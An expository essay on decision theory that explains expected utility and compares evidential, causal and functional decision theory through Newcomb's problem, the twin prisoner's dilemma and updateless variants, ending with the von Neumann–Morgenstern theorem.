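# Expected-value maximisation as a common core of decision theories, and their treatment of acausal dependence

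## What a decision theory has to specify

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should fit its beliefs and desires. The agent is usually a single person, but the theory applies to anything that can deliberate and act. The orthodox rule for choices under uncertainty, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), is that an agent should prefer the option with the greatest expected value, where the values are the agent's own.

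Evidential, causal and functional decision theory are three of the best-known decision theories, and *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) classifies all three as expected utility theories. They share the maxim "maximise expected utility", but their followers choose differently in some cases where a million dollars is at stake. The theories must therefore disagree about something other than the maxim.

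Decision theories disagree mostly about probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares quote the philosopher James Joyce, who holds that the theories are "disagreeing about the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated", not about what is valuable. An agent compares options by imagining taking each of them, and the theories differ over what else the agent should imagine being different.

### Options, states and outcomes

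An option, or act, is something the agent can choose to do. A state is a condition of the world that matters to the choice but is outside the agent's control. An option and a state together produce an outcome. The agent's probability for a state measures how confident she is that it holds, and her utility for an outcome measures how much she wants it.

In *Decision Theory*, Thoma describes someone deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. This person thinks the boat is as likely to be seaworthy as not.

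| | Boat seaworthy (probability 0.5) | Boat not seaworthy (probability 0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live on the boat | 200 | 20 | 110 |
| Stay in home town | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For an option A with outcomes O₁, …, Oₘ in states S₁, …, Sₘ:

EU(A) = p(S₁)·u(O₁) + … + p(Sₘ)·u(Oₘ)

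Living on the boat therefore has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, compared with 100 for staying, so she should go. With the same utilities, she should stay if the probability she gives to the better outcome on the boat is below 4/9, or about 44 per cent.

Thoma admits that her table leaves out far too much. The would-be sailor also cares whether she will have enough money for the year, so how much she wants "life on a boat, no storm damage" depends on her savings. Joyce's rule is that the description of an outcome must include any circumstance that would change how much the agent wants it. Following this rule strictly produces enormous tables, so people use coarser ones and hope they give the same answer.

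The utilities also need a defined meaning, since nobody can tell by introspection that an outcome has a utility of 200. A ranking of outcomes isn't enough, because it doesn't always determine which gamble has the higher average. Suppose one coin flip gives outcomes numbered 2 or 4, and another gives outcomes numbered 0 or 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5. Replacing the 5 with 10 preserves the ranking of outcomes but gives the second flip the higher average. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, solved this problem by using preferences between lotteries to measure utility. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her utility scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff.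 The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1 represent the same preferences as 1, 4 and 5. A utility of 3 for one person therefore can't be equated with a utility of 3 for another without further assumptions.

### Expected money and expected utility

Maximising expected money has a problem, even as a rule for someone who only wants to be richer. Nicolaus Bernoulli found it in 1713, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* gives the modern form of his game. A casino flips a fair coin until it lands heads. It pays $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and doubles the payment for each further flip. Each possible stopping point adds one dollar to the expected payment (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, …), and there are infinitely many, so the expected payment exceeds any finite price. Someone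 following the rule would therefore give their life savings for a ticket, which seems absurd when the player has a three in four chance of winning $4 or less.

Cramér, in 1728, and Daniel Bernoulli, ten years later, replied that money matters for the use a person can make of it, and that an extra dollar does less for the rich than for the poor. If utility grows as the square root of the prize, which was one of Cramér's suggestions, the expected utility of this game is about 2.41, the same as the utility of a certain $5.83. This resolves the problem for money, but if the prizes are worth 2, 4, 8 and so on in units of utility, the expected utility is infinite. Some theorists have concluded that a rational agent's utilities must have an upper limit.

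### Three questions for a complete theory

In the boat table, moving aboard neither makes the hull sounder nor indicates that it is sound. Often, though, the choice does affect the state or give evidence about it. The chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If he is going to pass, he would rather have had fun than studied (utility 5 against 1). If he is going to fail, he would still rather have had fun (−2 against −8). He concludes that he should not study.

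His mistake is to treat passing as independent of studying. He is 90 per cent confident of passing if he studies and only 20 per cent confident if he does not, so each option needs its own probabilities. Studying then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. He should study according to all the rival theories, because studying is both a cause of passing and evidence that he will pass.

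The two can come apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias: heads on one toss is evidence for heads on the next, but has no influence on it. So "the probability of passing if he studies" has more than one reading. It might be the probability that an observer would give to his passing after learning that he studied, or it might be a probability that reflects only what studying brings about. A theory needs a supposition rule, which lays down what else changes, and what stays fixed, when an agent supposes that it takes an option. Applying the rule to an option yields a prospect, a probability distribution over that option's outcomes. (Some authors use "prospect" for the option itself. The distinction matters here because two theories can attach different prospects to one and the same option.)

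To rank its prospects, an agent needs a scoring rule, which assigns each prospect a value. Expected utility is one of several scoring rules. A very cautious sailor who looked only at the worst case would compare 20 with 100 and stay at home. Arguments for ranking lotteries by expected utility do not settle which supposition rule is right. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, concerns lotteries whose probabilities are already given, so it does not settle where an agent should get the probabilities for its own acts.

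Most real decisions also come in sequence, so a theory has to cover how choices at different times fit together. Suppose the sailor resolves in spring to buy the boat but to turn back if a surveyor finds rot. In autumn the surveyor finds rot, but by then she would rather press on. The theory has to specify whether the plan binds her or she should decide afresh. It also has to specify whether she should buy the boat at all if she can foresee in spring that she will press on. One answer is updateless choice, in which the agent picks a policy covering every observation it might make, from the standpoint it held before making any of them.

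In principle, almost any answer to one of these questions can be combined with almost any answer to the others. Evidential, causal and functional decision theory disagree mainly about supposition, and two cases have done the most to reveal this disagreement.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960, and Nozick (1969) first discussed it in print in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent stands before two boxes. One is clear and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both, and she keeps the contents. A predictor has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that she would take both. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the predictor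 has been right 99 per cent of the time.

| | Predictor forecast "opaque box only" | Predictor forecast "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, spells out conditions that most tellings of Newcomb's problem leave unstated. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. The agent has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, so her thinking does not affect their contents. She knows everything about the setup except the prediction. She cares only about the money she gets this one time, and has no reputation to build for a later round.

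Neal also requires the predictor to be right equally often about people who take one box and people who take both. An overall success rate of 99 per cent would not be enough, because if 99 people in 100 took both boxes, a machine that predicted "both" every time would reach that rate. A person could then learn nothing from her choice about what was in the box.

In Newcomb's problem, people who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with $1 million, and people who take both boxes nearly always leave with $1,000. But the million is already there or already absent when they choose, and in either case taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, while functional decision theory and the standard form of evidential decision theory recommend taking only the opaque box. Neal notes that fifty-seven years of debate have not produced a consensus.

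Some philosophers doubt that such an odd case deserves attention. Arif Ahmed, who has written on evidential decision theory, calls it a science-fictional situation that no real person will ever face. Neal partly disagrees. He argues that in some arrangements a predictor with present-day technology could use ordinary statistical patterns in people's choices to predict them well enough for the evidential and causal recommendations to conflict. But he thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the agent's thoughts, which is beyond present technology and perhaps beyond any. The 99 per cent predictor is therefore best taken as an idealisation of a less accurate one that could exist.

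### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, it looks like this, the agent's payoff standing first in each cell and the other player's second:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

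The numbers are utilities, each on the player's own scale, and they already include anything a player cares about, such as loyalty or guilt. Whatever the other player does, the agent does better by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. The same holds for the other player. Yet both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.

In the twin version, the other player is the agent's psychological duplicate. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. They sit in separate rooms, and neither can affect what the other does. Each can be practically certain that they will choose alike, so the outcomes worth 5 and 0 will almost certainly not occur. Should that affect what the agent does?

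Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two problems differ only in inessential details. In his version of the prisoners' dilemma, each prisoner may take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves the $1,000. As in Newcomb's problem, the agent can take a sure $1,000 but can do nothing now to affect whether the million comes. The million depends on a prediction of the agent's own choice in Newcomb's problem, and on the choice of someone who resembles the agent in the prisoners' dilemma. Lewis connected the two by pointing out that a good way to predict what a person will do is to put a replica of her in a replica of her situation and watch. The other prisoner can serve as such a replica, though often a poor one.

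A poor one will do. With a thousand and a million at stake, Lewis calculated, the two ways of reasoning part company as soon as the agent puts the average reliability of the prediction above 50.05 per cent. Nor does the forecast have to come first. It could come during the choice or after it, so long as the choice has no effect on it. (The 5, 3, 1, 0 table departs from Lewis's in one small respect. Taking the thousand always adds exactly $1,000, whereas defecting adds 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Defection remains better in each column.)

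### Acausal dependence

In both cases the agent's choice carries information about something it does not cause. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) defines a problem as "Newcomblike" when an action provides evidence about the state of the world beyond the action's causal effect. Causal decision theorists can accept this evidence as confidently as their opponents. They can grant, for example, that the predictor is right 99 times in 100, or that an agent's twin will almost certainly do as she does.

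Acausal dependence is a relation between two agents' choices that a theory counts as relevant to deciding although neither choice causes the other. Decision theories disagree about whether an agent should take such a relation into account, so whether a case contains acausal dependence varies with the theory, even when everyone agrees on which agents resemble each other and how often the forecasts come true. The term leaves open whether an agent has any reason to care about the relation.

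Leslie (1991) thought that an agent can plainly get things done through a double he does not causally affect. He imagined a double in another half of the universe who cannot fail to do what he does. If Leslie wants a bird killed there, he need only throw a stone in the right way here. He called this "quasi-causing" and conceded that it is not true causation, but held that it is just as good for getting things done. Lewis, whose argument Leslie was building on, disagreed. In a prisoner's dilemma, Lewis would take the thousand however sure he was that the other prisoner would choose as he did, because taking it would not affect whether he got the million.

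## One formula with different probabilities: evidential, causal and functional decision theory

Leslie and Lewis need not disagree about any fact concerning a double. They disagree about what an agent should take to vary when he supposes that he acts. The rest of the calculation can be written in a form that leaves this question open. For an option A with possible outcomes O₁, …, Oₙ:

EU(A) = P(O₁, supposing A)·u(O₁) + … + P(Oₙ, supposing A)·u(Oₙ)

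Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, distinguished an evidential way of supposing that an agent performs act A from a causal one. Yudkowsky and Soares drew on their formula for expected utility and added a functional way of supposing A. Evidential decision theory (EDT), causal decision theory (CDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) all maximise expected utility, but each calculates it with the probabilities that result from its own way of supposing A.

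Joyce's remark about the "epistemic perspective" comes from his 1999 book on causal decision theory, and he was thinking mainly of the evidential and causal theories. His representation theorem derives expected-utility maximisation from axioms about preference and belief. It fits either theory, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it also fits FDT.

### Which states count as independent

Introductory treatments often use a simpler formula, in which each state has a single probability whatever the agent does. This is safe only if the states are independent of the options, and the student's passing was not independent of his studying. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out that evidential and causal theorists can both keep the simpler formula if each side uses its own definition of "independent". For evidential theorists, a state is independent of an option if the agent would not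 change her probability for the state on learning that she takes the option. Causal theorists instead require that the option have no influence on the state.

Newcomb's problem comes out differently under the two requirements. The usual table has a column for each forecast. Those states are causally independent of the choice, since the predictor has already filled the boxes, but they are not evidentially independent of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another table for the same problem:

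| | Forecast is right | Forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time both about people who take one box and about people who take two, the agent's choice is no evidence about whether the forecast is right. An evidential theorist can therefore use fixed probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 for the columns, and taking one box has a far higher expected value. Neither row is better in both columns, so the argument that taking both boxes is better in every state does not apply to this table. A causal theorist will object that the agent influences which column she is in. If the million is in the box, taking only that box makes the forecast right and taking both makes it wrong.

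### Conditioning on the act

In EDT, "the probability of O, supposing A" is the ordinary conditional probability of O given A, which is the probability that A and O both happen divided by the probability that A happens. It measures how confident the agent would be of O if she learned that she would do A. Gibbard and Harper called the resulting sum the "value" of an act, meaning its value as news.

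With a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, and with utilities equal to dollars, the calculation for Newcomb's problem is:

- Opaque box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The predictor does not have to be nearly this good. If it is right with probability r about either choice, taking one box is worth r × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking one box is worth more when (2r − 1) × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000, or when r is above 0.5005. Lewis found the same threshold, 50.05 per cent, for the prisoner's dilemma.

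Conditioning gives more controversial advice when a correlation does not involve prediction. In the 1950s tobacco companies suggested that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes someone who believes this. She assigns utility 1 to smoking without cancer, 0 to neither, −9 to smoking with cancer and −10 to cancer without smoking. She thinks cancer is 80 per cent likely given that she smokes and 20 per cent likely given that she does not. The evidential expected utility of smoking is 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, compared with −2 for not smoking. EDT seems to recommend that she give up something she enjoys, although she is certain that doing so will not protect her.

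Supporters of EDT answer with the tickle defence. If the gene works by producing a desire to smoke, she can notice whether she has the desire. Once she knows that, smoking gives her no further evidence about her genes, so the two conditional probabilities become equal and EDT lets her smoke. Ellery Eells argued that the same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem. The agent's beliefs and desires cause both her choice and the forecast, so if she knows them, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box. EDT would then recommend taking both boxes. The defence works only if the agent knows herself very well. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Simon Huttegger found that the two theories may still disagree if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than she does. The figure of $990,000 applies only if the agent's choice still gives her evidence about the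 box.

Another difficulty is that such a conditional probability is undefined when the agent gives the act a probability of zero. An agent who was certain that she would take $1 rather than $100 could not evaluate taking the $100. Lewis's answer to a related worry was that someone who is still deliberating is not yet sure what she will do. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a little uncertainty does not help. They imagine an agent who nearly always takes the $1, and who would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray disturbed her brain, in which case she would need a $1,000 hospital check. Taking the $100 would be evidence of a cosmic ray, so EDT recommends taking the $1, which confirms her expectation. The example shows that EDT can make a bad expectation self-fulfilling, but not why a sensible agent would have had that expectation.

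### Intervening on the act

Causal theorists such as Gibbard and Harper begin from the idea that someone facing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if she performed it. This differs from asking what is the case if she does perform it. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with the German nuclear programme in the Second World War. If Germany did have a nuclear weapon in 1944, something must have stopped Hitler from using it, because we know he didn't use one. If Germany had had a nuclear weapon in 1944, he would probably have used it. In the first case we add a supposition to everything we believe and look for the best explanation. In the second we imagine history changing at one point and work out what would have followed.

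The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a precise method for the second kind of supposition. It uses a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. A simple graph for Newcomb's problem has two paths:

- disposition → choice → payoff
- disposition → forecast → contents of the opaque box → payoff

The agent's disposition influences both her choice and the forecast, which is why they go together. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that she is disposed to take one box and that she is disposed to take both. With a 99 per cent predictor, her probability that the million is there is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5. To intervene on her choice, she does the following:

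1. She sets the choice to "opaque box only" and deletes the arrow from disposition to choice, so that the new value tells her nothing about her disposition.
2. She follows the arrows that lead out of the choice and recalculates whatever they reach, which here is only the payoff.
3. She leaves everything else as it was, so the probability that the million is there remains 0.5.

Taking one box therefore has an expected utility of $500,000. Repeating the steps with the choice set to "both boxes" gives $501,000. If she had conditioned on her choice instead, she would have kept the arrow and reasoned backwards along it from the choice to the disposition, then from the disposition to the forecast. Her probability for the million would have risen to 0.99 if she took one box and fallen to 0.01 if she took both.

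The starting probability does not affect CDT's recommendation. Let p be her probability that the million is there:

- Opaque box only: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Under CDT, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more for every value of p. A follower of CDT who understands this will expect to take both boxes and will expect the predictor to have foreseen it, so her p will be close to 0.01. She then values taking both boxes at about $11,000, as EDT does. The two theories still disagree about the value of taking only one box, which is $990,000 according to EDT and about $10,000 according to CDT.

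### Versions of causal decision theory

Causal theorists agree on holding the contents of the box fixed, but they have formulated the theory in several ways. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed using the probabilities of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if the agent did something, and Gibbard and Harper developed the proposal. Here, the probability of winning a million by taking one box is the agent's probability for "if I took only the opaque box, I would get a million".

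Such sentences are ambiguous. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow considers someone who has taken both boxes from a perfect predictor and left with $1,000. It can sound true that if she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would have won a million dollars. It can also sound true that if she had taken one box, that box would still have been empty and she would have won nothing. Causal theorists need the second reading, which holds fixed everything her choice does not influence. On the first reading, the counterfactual formula would recommend taking one box.

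The counterfactual version also assumes that there is always a fact about which outcome would result. In an example from Gallow, a ticket costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would have landed, then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false. Each gets a probability of zero, so the expected utility of buying the ticket is also zero, which wrongly makes buying it as good as declining.

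Lewis avoided this problem with dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis is a complete account of how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. She gives each hypothesis K a probability, and uses it to weight the value of the act under that hypothesis:

EU(A) = P(K₁)·u(A and K₁) + … + P(Kₙ)·u(A and Kₙ)

A hypothesis can specify chances rather than definite results, so the formula values the ticket correctly, at an average loss of $99.50. Newcomb's problem has two relevant hypotheses. On one, the agent gets $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,001,000 by taking both; on the other, she gets nothing by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both. Brian Skyrms used a similar formula, with hypotheses about the factors outside the agent's influence.

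Jordan Howard Sobel and Joyce doubted that there are always definite chances either. For example, Joyce thought there was no definite value for the objective chance that a child whom someone never has would have grown up to be a dentist. Their versions instead take the agent's probability for each world in which she does not perform the act and move it to similar worlds in which she does. Versions based on Pearl's graphs do the equivalent by holding fixed every variable that is not downstream of the choice.

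Philosophers disagree about how much these differences matter. In *Letters from Long Ago*, Rabinowicz recalls that Lewis considered them mainly matters of emphasis and formulation, an attitude Rabinowicz found too ecumenical. Armendt thought the versions were very much alike in spirit but differed in philosophically significant ways. Gallow proves that each option has the same value in all the main versions under certain assumptions, including that there is a fact about what would result from each option. Newcomb's problem satisfies these assumptions, and in all the versions taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one.

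### Intervening on the decision function

FDT uses the same kind of graph as CDT, but the agent intervenes at a different place. Yudkowsky and Soares treat her way of deciding as a mathematical function, which takes her beliefs and goals as input and gives a choice as output. A good predictor has worked out what this function yields, so its output belongs on both paths:

- output of the function → choice → payoff
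- output of the function → forecast → contents of the opaque box → payoff

To evaluate taking one box, the agent sets the output to "opaque box only" and follows the arrows. This changes her choice, the forecast and the contents of the opaque box, which is full with probability 0.99.

| Theory | Probability of the million, supposing one box | Probability of the million, supposing both | Expected utility of one box | Expected utility of both |
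|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.99 | 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT | p | p | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| FDT | 0.99 | 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The figures for EDT and FDT match, but the reasons for them are different. A follower of EDT counts every correlation between her choice and the world. A follower of FDT counts only what would differ if her decision function had a different output. The cancer gene does not depend on that output, so FDT agrees with CDT that the person who believes the tobacco companies should smoke. (Yudkowsky and Soares consider a standard version of the smoking case badly confused, because it requires the agent to be ignorant of her own desires, and they recommend that philosophers abandon it.)

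An obvious objection is that a follower of FDT will be nearly certain that she is going to take one box, and hence nearly certain that the million is there, so she might as well take the extra $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that when she imagines taking both boxes, she has to imagine her decision function giving a different answer, in which case the predictor would probably have left the box empty. She thinks that she and the predictor are like two calculators working on the same sum, and that it makes no sense to imagine one of them giving a different answer while the other stays the same. She does not believe that her choice sends a signal into the past.

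This reply requires the agent to reason from impossible suppositions. If the function in fact yields "one box", it does so as a matter of logic, so it could not have yielded "both". The agent can use Pearl's method to work out what follows from such a supposition only if she already has a graph showing what depends on the function. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody yet has a general way of constructing that graph, which raises the question of whether subjunctive dependence is well defined.

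The three theories agree about most decisions. They recommend the same act whenever the agent's choice is correlated with other things only because it causes them, which is why studying was the best option for the student under all three.

### Six theories on two axes

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, by Matt MacDermott, Tom Everitt and Francesco Belardinelli, classifies decision theories by how the agent supposes a choice and whether she uses her observations, which allows more combinations than EDT, CDT and FDT. She can suppose a choice by conditioning on it, by intervening in a physical causal graph, or by intervening in a "logical-causal" graph, where changing a function's output changes it everywhere. An updateful theory evaluates a single act given her observations, while an updateless theory evaluates a whole policy, or decision rule, without them.

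Their test cases include a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it forecasts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The table gives the recommendations for an agent who sees it full, as well as those for the ordinary problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
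|---|---|---|---|
| EDT (updateful) | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT (updateful) | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT (updateless) | one box | one box | cooperate |

EDT recommends taking both transparent boxes because the agent can see the million, so her choice no longer gives her evidence about it. The updateless theories recommend leaving the $1,000 because having a rule of leaving it makes the predictor likely to fill the other box. Whether anyone should follow such a rule after seeing the money is a question about choices over time.

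The row for updateless CDT is the most instructive. Although it is a causal theory, it recommends taking one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem, because it has the agent imagine having a different decision rule, and her rule causally influences the forecast. But it recommends defecting against a twin, because the two agents' rules have a common cause and changing hers would not physically change the twin's. FDT recommends cooperating because it treats the two rules as a single logical fact. The paper thereby separates two ideas that FDT combines. Updatelessness explains FDT's recommendation when the boxes are transparent, and FDT's logical notion of causation explains its recommendation against a twin.

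The theories also require different kinds of knowledge. An agent can learn the probabilities for EDT by watching similar people face the same decision and recording what they choose and what they get. For CDT, she could use a trial that randomly assigned people to take one box or both, if the predictor could not foresee the assignments. The million would then appear about equally often in the two groups. No one knows what experiment would reveal the effects of changing a function's output everywhere, which MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli call FDT's epistemic problem. They suggest that updateless EDT, which needs only observational data, is probably an adequate substitute. As far as they can tell, its recommendations differ from FDT's only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking case.

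### "Why ain'cha rich?"

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis describes how people who take one box, and usually get the million, taunt those who take both by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Lewis, who would take both, answers that he never had a choice about the million. It was not there when he and others like him chose, he says, because the predictor had reserved it for people who would choose irrationally.

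A count of winnings appears to favour whichever side does the counting. Suppose that 1,000 people take one box, 1,000 take both, and the predictor is right about 99 per cent of each group. Those who take one box average $990,000 and those who take both average $11,000. But the same people can be sorted by what was in the opaque box:

| | Took the opaque box only | Took both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Million present | 990 people, $1,000,000 each | 10 people, $1,001,000 each |
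| Box empty | 10 people, $0 each | 990 people, $1,000 each |

Among people who faced a full box, those who took both boxes did better by $1,000, and the same is true among people who faced an empty one. CDT uses this comparison, which holds the contents of the box fixed. EDT's expected utilities are the average winnings of everyone who took one box and of everyone who took both. Anyone who cites these averages as proof that one should take one box is therefore assuming that an agent should choose by conditional expectation, and anyone who cites the $1,000 advantage as proof that one should take both is assuming that she should hold the contents fixed.

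Causal theorists have tried to explain why the averages should be ignored. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* compares the averages with the wealth of airline passengers. People who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket does not make anyone rich. Similarly, those who took one box and won a million had better options to begin with. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, has an imaginary causal theorist conclude that the sign of rationality is how much wealth people create in the long run, not how much they have. This reply lets the causal theorist link rationality to riches, but an opponent who judges rationality by the averages has no reason to accept the new measure.

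Yudkowsky and Soares object to the claim that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. They agree that one could invent a problem to reward any bad theory, such as one in which a predictor gives money only to people who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet. But that predictor would reward a method of deciding, whereas Newcomb's predictor rewards a choice, and anyone can get the million by predictably making it. This answers the charge that the game is unfair to a particular kind of reasoner, but it does not show that an agent already standing in front of the boxes would gain by leaving the $1,000. Some causal theorists accept that, before the forecast, it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, but hold that it is still irrational to take only one box later.

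Lewis did not think that his answer refuted his opponents. Gibbard and Harper had concluded that a good enough predictor who rewards irrationality will make irrational people rich. Lewis asked whether an evidential theorist has to accept this whatever rationality turns out to be. He imagined a predictor who changes sides and announces that it will leave a million only for people who make the choice that EDT condemns. If the agent believes the announcement, that choice becomes excellent news, so EDT no longer condemns it and the story contradicts itself. An evidential theorist can never knowingly be in Lewis's position of expecting the rational choice to go with poverty, so she can consistently reject Gibbard and Harper's conclusion. Lewis concluded, with regret, that "it's a standoff". Bales later defended a similar view in *Richness and rationality* (2018), arguing that the question about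 riches does not settle whether CDT is adequate.

Causal theorists' favourite argument has a comparable weakness. They argue that taking both boxes dominates taking one, because it is better whether the opaque box is full or empty. A friend who had seen inside the opaque box and wanted the agent to do well would advise her to take both boxes in either case, so she knows what a fully informed adviser would recommend without asking. This is a strong consideration for anyone who thinks the aim of choosing is to do what is best given the actual contents of the box. But an evidential theorist will point out that people who act on such advice mostly end up with $1,000.

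Yudkowsky and Soares argue that every supposition rule has its own notion of dominance. The causal version compares the two choices while holding the forecast fixed. Their version holds fixed that the forecast nearly always matches the choice, so switching from one box to both makes the agent worse off. They conclude that dominance can't decide neutrally between theories, and they prefer to judge a theory by how much utility its followers tend to achieve. That standard isn't neutral either, because it compares the average winnings of different groups of people, and causal theorists deny that those averages should guide a choice.

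## What it means to say that an agent maximises expected utility

Saying that an agent maximises expected utility can mean three things, and the sailor who moved onto her boat because 110 is more than 100 did all of them at once:

- **Representation:** there are probabilities and utilities such that, of any two options, she prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- **Computation:** she works out expected utilities and chooses by the results.
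- **Norm:** she ought to choose an option with the highest expected utility.

An agent can fit the representation without calculating anything. Bradley (2015) points out in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* that if preferences are dispositions to choose, a theorist can ascribe them to anything whose choices have a pattern. Researchers have applied decision theory on this basis to animals, machines, groups and even plants, which do not calculate. Conversely, a person might calculate so carelessly that her choices fit no set of utilities. The norm of maximising expected utility could also be correct even if it were bad advice to calculate expected utilities. As Thoma notes, people who are poor at calculating them may do better with simple rules of thumb.

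Buchak (2016), in a survey also called *Decision Theory*, distinguishes a narrow reading of the norm, "given the utilities you have, maximise their expectation", from a wide one, "have preferences that maximise the expectation of some utility function". Suppose someone usually takes an umbrella when the forecast gives at least a 50 per cent chance of rain, but leaves it behind one day when she thinks rain is almost certain. Buchak would infer from her usual choices that she dislikes getting wet much more than carrying an umbrella, and that on this day she failed to act on her desires. She has therefore violated the narrow norm. The wide norm requires only that her preferences fit together, so she could also satisfy it by changing her other preferences to match this one.

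The narrow norm makes sense only if people have utilities that they can fail to maximise. Realists about utility think they do, because they take utility to be something like strength of desire. Constructivists, such as Leonard Savage, regard utilities as a convenient summary of preferences that obey certain axioms. On their view, someone whose preferences break the axioms has no utilities to maximise, and the only advice to give her is to have preferences that obey them.

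### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944) considered an agent who ranks lotteries. A lottery gives each of several outcomes a known probability, and its prizes can include tickets for other lotteries. There are four axioms:

- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
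- **Continuity:** if she prefers L to M and M to N, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between M and a lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.
- **Independence:** L is at least as good as M if and only if a p chance of L and a 1 − p chance of N is at least as good as a p chance of M and a 1 − p chance of N, for any lottery N and any p between 0 and 1.

Continuity rules out treating an outcome as so bad that no risk of it, however small, is worth taking. Thoma illustrates independence with someone who would rather play a game with a 10 per cent chance of winning a pitcher of beer than one with a 20 per cent chance of winning a pint. This preference should stay the same if the person learns that they might not get to play, provided that this is equally likely whichever game they pick.

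By the theorem, an agent obeys these axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expectation ranks lotteries exactly as she does. With finitely many outcomes, the main part of the proof takes four steps. Suppose she prefers the best outcome, B, to the worst, W.

1. **Calibrate.** For each outcome x, find the probability u(x) at which she is indifferent between x for certain and a lottery that gives B with probability u(x) and W otherwise. Continuity ensures that there is such a probability. Independence ensures that there is only one, because it makes a larger chance of B in place of W always better.
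2. **Substitute.** Take any lottery that gives x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Replace each prize with the lottery that she finds equally good. By independence, none of these replacements makes the whole any better or worse.
3. **Reduce.** Every ticket now leads to B or W. The total probability of B is p₁·u(x₁) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ), which is the expected utility of the original lottery. (This step treats a lottery over lotteries as the same thing as a single lottery with the same final probabilities.)
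4. **Compare.** She prefers whichever lottery reduces to a larger chance of B, so she prefers the one with the higher expected utility.

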